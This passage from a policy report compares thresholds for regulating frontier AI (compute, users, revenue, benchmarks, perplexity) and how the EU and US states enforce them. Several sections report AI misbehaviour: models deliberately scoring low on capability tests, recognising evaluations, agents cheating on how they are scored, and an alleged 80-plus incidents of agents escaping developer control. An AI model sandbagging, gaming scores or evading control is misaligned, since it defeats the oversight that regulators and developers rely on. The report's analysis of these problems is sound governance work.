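The number of agents is even less stable. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Demand may not fill this capacity, but the large difference between the two estimates shows that a count of agents means little unless we know which model they use.

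A volume trigger therefore adds little for services that people use directly. Röttger and colleagues' count of users is a better measure of how many people a model could influence. Inference volume is most useful as a trigger for internal agents, which have no users to count. It also passes the timing test for these agents, because a company that plans to launch tens of thousands of them knows the number before it starts.

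## Capability evaluations as a trigger

Training compute, user numbers, revenue and inference volume are indirect signs of what a model can do or how much depends on it. A regulator could test the model instead. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks and score the results. A law could then apply requirements to any model that scores above a chosen mark. Such a trigger would respond to capability gains from better data, algorithms and post-training, which compute thresholds largely miss.

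The EU AI Act comes close to using capability evaluations as a trigger. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and Annex XIII includes benchmarks among the criteria for designation. But the Act names no benchmark and sets no score, so a provider can't tell from a test result alone whether the heavier duties apply.

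### From a test score to a duty

To use a capability test as a trigger, a regulator has to choose which abilities to test, set a threshold, get the model to perform at its best, and decide who runs the test and when.

Regulators should choose which abilities to test based on the harm they want to prevent. A regulator worried about biological weapons might use the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. A regulator trying to identify the most advanced models would choose a general benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, which consists of science questions.

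A score threshold can quickly go out of date, as results on both tests show. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on virology questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, so a threshold set at the experts' average would already have covered o3 in 2025. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%, while Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A threshold that only the best models reached in 2024 would have covered many ordinary models two years later.

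The experts' average is a convenient threshold, but it doesn't measure how much a model helps someone who wants to cause harm. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing the risk with a suitable base case, which could be what the same person can do with a search engine. They also recommend a margin of safety, because estimates of risk and the safeguards against it are both uncertain. For example, if regulators thought that models became dangerous at 40% on the virology test, they might impose the duties from 25%. This would cover more harmless models, which is acceptable if the first duty is only to test further.

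The score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model usually does better with clear instructions, several attempts, suitable tools and time to reason, and malicious users will try all of these. Testers also need a version without safeguards, since a model that refuses every question about viruses scores zero even if it could answer them.

The developer can test soonest and knows the model best, but it has an interest in a low score. Outside testers are more independent but need access to an unreleased model. Testing just before release is too late if the developer already uses the model internally, so the test would have to come before internal use. It would also have to be repeated after major updates.

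### A proposed test for high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) give the most detailed design for such a trigger in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, one of the studies outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre. They combine the results of several benchmarks into one score and compare it with a reference model's score.

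They begin with a table of more than 30 models and their results on each benchmark. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between the models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this combination roughly measures general capability. In their four-benchmark example, they write each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by the benchmark's weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25. The accompanying table shows this calculation for an imaginary model.

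| Benchmark | Weight | Model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| **Total** | | | 6.22 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example of a reference model. It scores 0.99, so any model that scores 0.99 or more would count as having high-impact capabilities. The imaginary model scores 6.22 − 5.25 = 0.97, just below the cut-off. With 46% on GPQA Diamond, it would score 1.01 and pass the cut-off. One percentage point on that benchmark is about two questions, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so they would average three runs of most tests.

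They would spare weak models most of the testing by running the benchmarks in three steps. The marks below are illustrative.

| Step | Benchmark | What the model does | Mark needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MMLU-Pro | Answers questions on many subjects, with ten options each | 65% |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | Answers science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 40% |
| 2 | MATH level 5 | Solves the hardest of five levels of maths problems | 45% |
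| 3 | HumanEval | Writes short programs | None; counts towards the overall score |
| 3 | SWE-bench Verified, 50 of its 500 tasks | Fixes problems in real software | None; counts towards the overall score |
| 3 | MLE-bench, a smaller version | Carries out machine-learning projects | None; counts towards the overall score |

The two benchmarks at the bottom test agents, but the worked formula leaves them out. The order of the steps could also mean that a model specialised in programming fails the science questions and leaves the process before anyone tests its ability to work as an agent, which matters most for cyberattacks.

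The formula doesn't determine which reference model to use, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that legal and political choice to the enforcement authority. Because the Act's standard moves with the most advanced models, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would be much too low a reference in late 2026. Hobbhahn and colleagues advise placing the cut-off just below the least capable model in the most advanced group. But the authority must still decide whether that group contains three models or thirty, and that decision matters far more than the exact weights.

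The European AI Office, which advised the experts on this research, has also begun to look at testing models from inside the companies that build them. It has used an online form to invite people with experience of risk evaluations to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. In a companion study on safety benchmarks, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), the JRC's outside experts recommend running expensive safety tests only on models that pass a general capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses.

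### Worn-out tests and hidden abilities

Benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. They thought HumanEval might already have reached this point in May 2025. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had also lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

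The four-benchmark formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, which a model would get by answering every question correctly. A model with the example's 70% on MMLU-Pro and 90% on HumanEval, but o1-high's results on the other two benchmarks, would already score about 3.05, leaving little room to distinguish a strong model from an extraordinary one.

Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. Regular updates keep the measure useful for finding the most advanced models, but they have the same weakness as a sliding compute threshold. A fixed cut-off makes more sense for a specific danger, such as help with a virus.

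Regulators could keep their test questions secret so that no model could learn them in training. But then a provider could not test its own model in advance to find out whether the duties applied. A mix of public questions for self-assessment and hidden ones for occasional checks may work best.

A developer could also make its model deliberately do badly on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues think that reputation discourages this, since customers see the same benchmark results. They would also forbid training on the test questions and replace the company's result with the regulator's if the regulator got a much better one using the same method. The reputation argument is good for general benchmarks but much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because few customers choose a model for its virology knowledge, and a model could fail a virology test and still sell well.

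Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. This shows that models can often tell the difference, but not that they hide their abilities when they do. The ExploitGym agents, however, did act on their beliefs about how OpenAI would score them, and cheated. A high score obtained by cheating overstates the tested skill, but that should give a regulator little reassurance.

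A harmless model that cheats its way to a high score may trigger some extra duties, while a dangerous model that scores low by concealing its ability escapes them. The regulator therefore has more reason to investigate low scores than high ones. It could look for suspicious gaps, such as excellent results in chemistry and biology but almost no knowledge of viruses.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

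Many leading developers already have their own capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards (Raman et al.). California's SB 53 made part of this commitment compulsory by requiring large frontier developers to publish frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

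Under these rules, the company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has passed it, and is expected to act on that judgement. Anthropic's framework under SB 53, for example, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk that AI systems sabotage work or escape control. It sorts models into tiers by their abilities in each area.

Letting developers set their own capability thresholds suits a field in which they know the most about their models and tests change quickly. It works less well when a company has a commercial reason to set the threshold high. SB 53 bans false statements about following a framework, but a company can comply with that ban while following a framework with weak thresholds.

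Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much judgement can be involved in deciding whether a threshold has been met. According to SmarterX, a company that produces an AI podcast, the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes AI doubling the rate of progress or expects it to. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

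Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR's measure may not match the one in Anthropic's policy, but its estimate also suggests that the observed acceleration was not far from the threshold. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's judgement or METR's.

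An expectation is a sensible trigger for this risk because a company that waited to observe the acceleration might have little time left to respond. But it makes the threshold almost impossible for an outsider to enforce, because nobody can prove that a company did not expect something. More measurement would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

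### The American interventions of June 2026

The US government has restricted models without publishing any threshold. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

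Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. This seems fair, because a company that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market has a strong reason to treat a request as mandatory, whatever the executive order says about voluntary cooperation.

Official judgement has advantages over a score. Officials can respond to a danger that no benchmark covers, use classified information and act within days. Without a fixed threshold, developers also can't train their models to stay just below it. But companies can't predict when the government will intervene, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats competitors alike. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

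The European Commission also has a lot of discretion in designating models, but it must consider the published criteria in Annex XIII, and a provider can later ask it to reconsider. A US law could keep the speed of the June interventions and add similar protections, such as requiring the government to give its reasons afterward and allowing a quick appeal.

### Pacing AI by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that would replace a set of tests with a single number. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would be stronger than the duties in current laws, since a developer without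 the safeguards would have to stop.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward eight days earlier. It describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any later training. For each token in a sample, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, reverse the sign and average the results over the sample. This average is the loss:

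loss = average of −log(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The losses below come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and the perplexities assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

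| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| Models begin to solve open maths problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Pachocki's next expected jump in capability | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Perplexity improves when developers find better algorithms or data, even if they use no more compute, and it is available before post-training and release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He replied to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

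The main weakness of a trigger based on pre-training loss is that it misses what developers do after pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have had little effect while developers were creating reasoning models.

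Kaplan argues that a limit on loss alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This objection is strong, but Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, and limiting several measures would leave developers less room to switch methods.

Comparing companies is also difficult because each measures loss on its own code. Average loss per token depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens and the model predicts the code as a whole equally well, the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. The average rises from 0.76 to about 0.84, and the model looks less capable. thezvi notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve came from how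 the company measured it, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data.

A regulator could solve part of this by running every model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. This would require access to the pre-trained models, which companies guard closely. OpenAI's proposal does not yet deal with such questions. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan favours independent testers and evaluators embedded in the companies, and suggests that scrutiny by regulators might discourage gaming.

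Perplexity is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a limit. A sharp fall in loss would give a company, and any regulator with access to the figure, reason to test the new model thoroughly before the company trains it further. Testing could still be necessary if loss did not change.

### A cheap first filter

Transformer defends compute thresholds on the grounds that capability tests take time and most models are harmless. It distinguishes dangers that already exist, such as biased decisions, from "anticipated" ones, such as expert help with a biological weapon, which are likely to appear first in the most advanced models. Regulators would use compute to find those models, test them for the anticipated dangers, and impose restrictions only if the tests found them. If a whole generation of models passed, regulators could raise the threshold.

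The alternative, on this account, is to test every new model, which would mean thousands of evaluations of models that obviously pose no such danger and would ruin many startups. Critics who want to measure risk directly therefore still need a way to choose which models to measure. Raman and colleagues likewise describe compute as the common initial metric for this purpose. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act treats the compute threshold as an initial one that capability benchmarks should supplement.

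The argument for having a filter is very strong, but the argument for using training compute as the filter has weakened since 2024, when Transformer observed that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. McCandlish's disclosure that Anthropic trained some frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP undermines that pattern, especially because the figure includes post-training, as the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. According to IT之家, McCandlish concluded that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI accelerates research.

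Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would make it an effective filter again for a while. Transformer suggests other fixes, such as counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or copying versions of SB 1047 that also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It calls the last idea "a bit of a fudge" because developers would have to judge for themselves what counts as similar.

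The first steps of Hobbhahn and colleagues' procedure could make that judgement much more precise. They suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Even at those limits, running one benchmark on 1,000 models would cost $1 million and take 3,000 working days, spread across all the developers. Most providers already run MMLU-Pro. Transformer's objection to testing every model therefore holds for dangerous-capability tests, which need experts and a lot of effort, but is much weaker for a cheap general benchmark.

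A law could require closer testing of any model that exceeds either the compute threshold or a set score on a few cheap benchmarks. The compute threshold would identify large training runs before they start, and the benchmarks would catch small models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A developer might still train a model to do badly on the benchmarks, but the model would then have poor public scores on tests that customers use to compare models.

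Neither filter would find a small model that is dangerous in only one field. A model trained on viral DNA may be unable to answer a question in English, so general benchmarks can't measure its capabilities. For such models, regulators would need a separate filter based on the training data or the intended use, as Executive Order 14110 had for biological sequences. The JRC's experts partly address this by recommending closer tests for any model that companies intend for high-risk uses, however low its general score.

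## How the triggers are enforced

Most triggers start with a number that the company calculates itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups and their supporters, who complain that the EU's heaviest duties for AI models rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

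### From a company's estimate to a fine

The EU AI Act requires developers to measure their own training compute and notify the Commission only if the total passes 10^25 FLOP. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model but estimated 9 × 10^24 would therefore not notify the Commission. Whether anyone finds the error depends on what the AI Office can demand. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers that have been available to the Office since 2 August 2026.

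The AI Office can first request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For a compute threshold, it would ask for the number of chips and how long they ran, then multiply the two.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the source code, the parameters and access to the computers that host the model. It can ask for the same access as the provider's own employees, and for more if the evaluation needs it. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. The AI Office could count the parameters to check one of the two factors in the formula for training compute. The other factor, the number of training tokens, would still come from the provider.

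The Commission can tell a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

As a last step, the Commission can fine the provider, but it must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it applies only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The developer in the example may have a defence, because its estimate is 25% too low and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. It would lose that defence if its engineers knew the true figure. Giving a false answer to a request, or none, is also an infringement in itself. Article 101, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text,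 sets the same 3% maximum for this, although Christoph gives 1%.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. For turnovers below €500 million, the €15 million limit is higher, so a startup with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its annual sales. The requirement that fines be proportionate should prevent this, but the Act's special limit for small companies covers only the fines in Article 99, not those for model providers.

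The procedure works less well for user numbers. A company whose model is below the compute threshold has no duty to report that it has 12,000 business customers, and it could object that the figure isn't needed to assess its compliance, since none of its current duties depend on it. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis after an alert from the scientific panel, because Article 90 then lets it use its powers to assess the matter. But the panel would need a reason to raise the alert, and the most obvious one would be the user numbers that the Commission lacks.

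### The first requests and the people who read them

In August, the AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their heavier duties, Mätzler notes.

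The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, relaying a Euronews report). It asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. As of early December 2026, no fine or market restriction against a model provider was publicly known.

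*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. If so, the regulator relied on OpenAI's willingness to publish.

The evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three days after that report, the Commission announced that the AI Office would expand by 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), but it is unclear how many of them will evaluate models. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 is about right, there will be more than two models for each of the 36 staff. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according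 to Christoph.

The shortage matters much more for evaluations than for requests. A small team can send 30 requests, and the companies do most of the work. Testing a frontier model thoroughly or reconstructing an incident takes skilled people, as METR's study of the Hugging Face attack showed. The AI Office can appoint independent experts, and the scientific panel has 60 members, but Christoph warns that few outsiders are qualified to assess frontier models.

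### When a user count decides who supervises

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's July 2026 amendment of the Act, also made the number of users a factor in who supervises an AI system. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems. The first covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as border control and the courts. The second covers systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise most other systems.

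ChatGPT belongs to both groups, so its designation in August made little difference to who supervises it under the AI Act. The 45 million threshold matters for companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose an online marketplace runs a shopping assistant under its own name, using another company's model. A national authority supervises the assistant if the marketplace has 40 million EU users, but the AI Office takes over if it has 50 million and the Commission designates it. Supervision of a service close to the threshold, such as Roblox with 46.6 million declared users, could presumably return to national authorities if the service lost its designation.

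This can affect how closely anyone checks. According to 高, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision. The AI Office also has some powers over these systems that Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not give it over models.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
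| Information | Requests, with fines for refusing | Voluntary requests, or binding decisions |
| Inspections | None listed | Remote or on site |
| Maximum fine for most infringements | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for false information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily penalties for continued refusal | None set | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

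For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies in each case. The AI Office could visit the offices of a company that runs a shopping assistant more easily than those of the company that trained the assistant's underlying model. This seems backwards for checking training compute, because the relevant records are in the model developer's data centre.

Even with this competence over systems, a model that reaches 100 million people through a designated platform must pass the compute threshold or receive its own designation before the systemic-risk duties apply. But the AI Office would see both the platform's user numbers and the system built on the model, which could help it decide which models to examine.

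### Penalties in California and New York

In the US states, the attorney general enforces the rules instead of the Commission. Only the attorney general can bring a case under California's SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The violations include failing to file a required document or report an incident, making false statements about the company's safety framework, and breaking that framework. Private citizens can't sue.

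These fines are small for the companies they apply to. A large frontier developer has revenue of over $500 million, so New York's maximum for a repeated violation is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for a company with $20 billion it is 0.015%. A legislature could defend small fines by arguing that the duties mostly concern paperwork and that publicity hurts more than the fine. That argument is good for a company with a reputation to protect, but weaker for one deciding whether to conceal an incident, because concealment also avoids the publicity.

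New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers more continuously than any California agency. Large frontier developers that are privately held must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and the office can fine developers $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. It can also write further rules, including new reporting requirements, whereas SB 53 gives its overseeing agency no such broad power (Davis Wright Tremaine). The public will also be able to report incidents.

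Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which both states define narrowly and in much the same way. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and its reported damage was far below the $1 billion set for such a risk. Unless OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in a way that counts under the definition, even a developer well above every threshold would probably not have had to report such an attack.

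### The case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules, general laws that do not depend on compute or revenue. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Each defendant could have to pay $2,500 for each proven violation, return improperly obtained money and surrender profits. Bonta also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

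The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe $400,000. If it counted one for each of a million people misled by a false statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The court order is probably the more important remedy, since it could impose safeguards that no threshold-based California law requires.

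The complaint contains the best evidence so far of what companies leave out of their own accounts. According to Bonta, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Investigators had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. These are allegations, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident, but a gap this large shows why a regulator needs the power to demand records.

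OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and safeguards OpenAI has since produced (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

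SB 53 itself could have been tested earlier, in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied (Nolan 2026). The group could not take the matter to court itself, so enforcement depended on the attorney general taking it up.

### Whether the state laws will survive

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". In a later policy framework, his administration called on Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the New York and California laws to be prime targets.

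An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to pass a statute. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed an attempt to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which probably makes a broad override harder to pass. Congress could still replace the state thresholds with a federal one, so the dispute between Anthropic and David Sacks over 10^25 FLOP matters.

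A federal override limited to AI-specific laws might not stop lawsuits like Bonta's, because they rely on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and apply to every industry. States could then still punish a company after an incident but could no longer enforce the duties that might have warned them beforehand. New York's act offers a compromise by letting its new office accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of those the act requires.

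### Checks that don't depend on the company's word

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies, which rent out AI chips, could help regulators by recording who used how much compute and checking customers' claims against those records. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a related scheme modelled on the "know your customer" rules for banks. Cloud companies would confirm the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute and report them to the government.

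Cloud records give only the maximum compute a customer could have used, because the cloud company knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long but may not know how hard they worked. At full speed, 60,000 A100 chips running for a week perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but at 40% of full speed they perform about 4.5 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. A record of that rental would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but not proof that the customer exceeded the threshold. A record of 30,000 chip-weeks would show that the customer stayed below it, at least with that supplier. If the customer had rented another 30,000 from a competitor, neither supplier would see the total, so someone has to combine the records.

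Verification through cloud companies also fails for the largest developers that train in their own data centres. Google, for example, both rents out chips and builds frontier models, so it would be verifying itself. Chip records can confirm training compute, but they don't show how many people use a model. A cloud company can count the customers using a model only when it runs the model for them, not when it just rents them machines.

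Accountants already audit revenue, and the Digital Services Act requires outside audits of the largest services, but the AI Act does not require one for a provider's compute estimate. One figure can sometimes be checked against another. For example, a chatbot company that earns $300 million a year from $20-a-month subscriptions must have about 1.25 million subscribers on average, so a report of 800,000 users would be wrong.

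Outside estimates can help a regulator decide which companies to question. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates of training compute are typically off by a factor of about two. They are too imprecise to justify a fine but accurate enough to flag a company that reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model estimated at 3 × 10^25.

Employees know more than outside analysts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for companies that build on their models. The second channel could be very useful for checking user counts, because a company with a million app users would know if the model's developer had left them out. SB 53's protections are narrower. They cover staff who assess safety risks and report serious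 dangers, which probably leaves out an accountant who notices that the company has understated its revenue.

### Staying under the line

The simplest way to avoid a duty is to stay just below the threshold that triggers it. A developer that plans a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can cut it to 9.5 × 10^24, about 10% less, and lose very little capability. Regulators could check whether an unusual number of reported figures fall just below the threshold, as economists do with incomes just below a tax band. A cluster there would show that some companies were adjusting their numbers, but not which ones.

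Regulators can also reduce the benefit of staying just below a compute threshold. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP avoids automatic classification, but the Commission can still designate it. The frontier laws of California and New York give officials no such power, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations can be certain they don't apply to it. Revenue is harder to keep below a threshold, though a company with $505 million in sales might delay $10 million of invoices until January and postpone its heavier duties by a year.

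Splitting a company to stay under a threshold is harder than splitting a product, because the state laws add up affiliates' revenue. The Digital Services Act designates each service separately, so a company with 60 million users might divide them between two apps with 30 million each. It would have to persuade people to use separate apps, which would be a major obstacle for most companies but not for one that already sells the same chatbot under several brands.

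Sales through other companies can have the same effect without any intention to evade. Suppose 9,000 businesses in the EU register with a model's developer and another 5,000 get the model through a cloud company. The developer's records would show fewer than the 10,000 in Annex XIII, although the model is available to 14,000. A regulator would notice only if it collected numbers from both the developer and the cloud company.

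The law itself causes some of the delay in counting. Besides the delays from averaging periods and revenue years, the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. These older models may have gathered many users, and a reach trigger is supposed to catch such models. Many of those users will have moved to newer models by 2027, which limits the harm from the delay but also means the trigger will have done little for them.

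### Models that nobody can count

Any count based on the developer's records can miss use of an open-weight model, because a company that has downloaded the parameters can run them on its own machines without telling anyone.

Large companies already build on such models. In October 2025, for example, Airbnb's chief executive said the company used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

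Suppose a law gave extra duties to any model with 10 million American users. Alibaba might not know how many people use its models through other companies. But a company that uses them, such as Airbnb, knows which models it uses and how many customers they serve. The users can be counted if the law requires the company that offers the model to the public to report them, as Röttger and colleagues propose.

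A government could also avoid counting users by barring foreign models from its own contracts. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a user threshold, because the government can check its own contractors. But it would depend on where a model comes from, not on how many people a fault in it would affect.

No reporting rule would reach people who run a model on their own computers for their own purposes. There are probably too few of them to matter for harms that depend on how many people use a model, but deliberate misuse may take only one person.

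Sanctions are also limited once an open-weight model has been released. The Commission can order the provider to withdraw the model, and the provider can remove it from its website, but neither can delete copies that others have already made. The Commission can still fine a developer within its reach, but the fine would not affect the people running those copies.

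## Which triggers catch which models

The triggers are easiest to compare on the same set of models. Three of the seven models below are based on figures from real products, and the other four are invented but realistic.

1. Widely used frontier model: its training took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. It has 159 million monthly users in the EU, as ChatGPT search did in early 2026.
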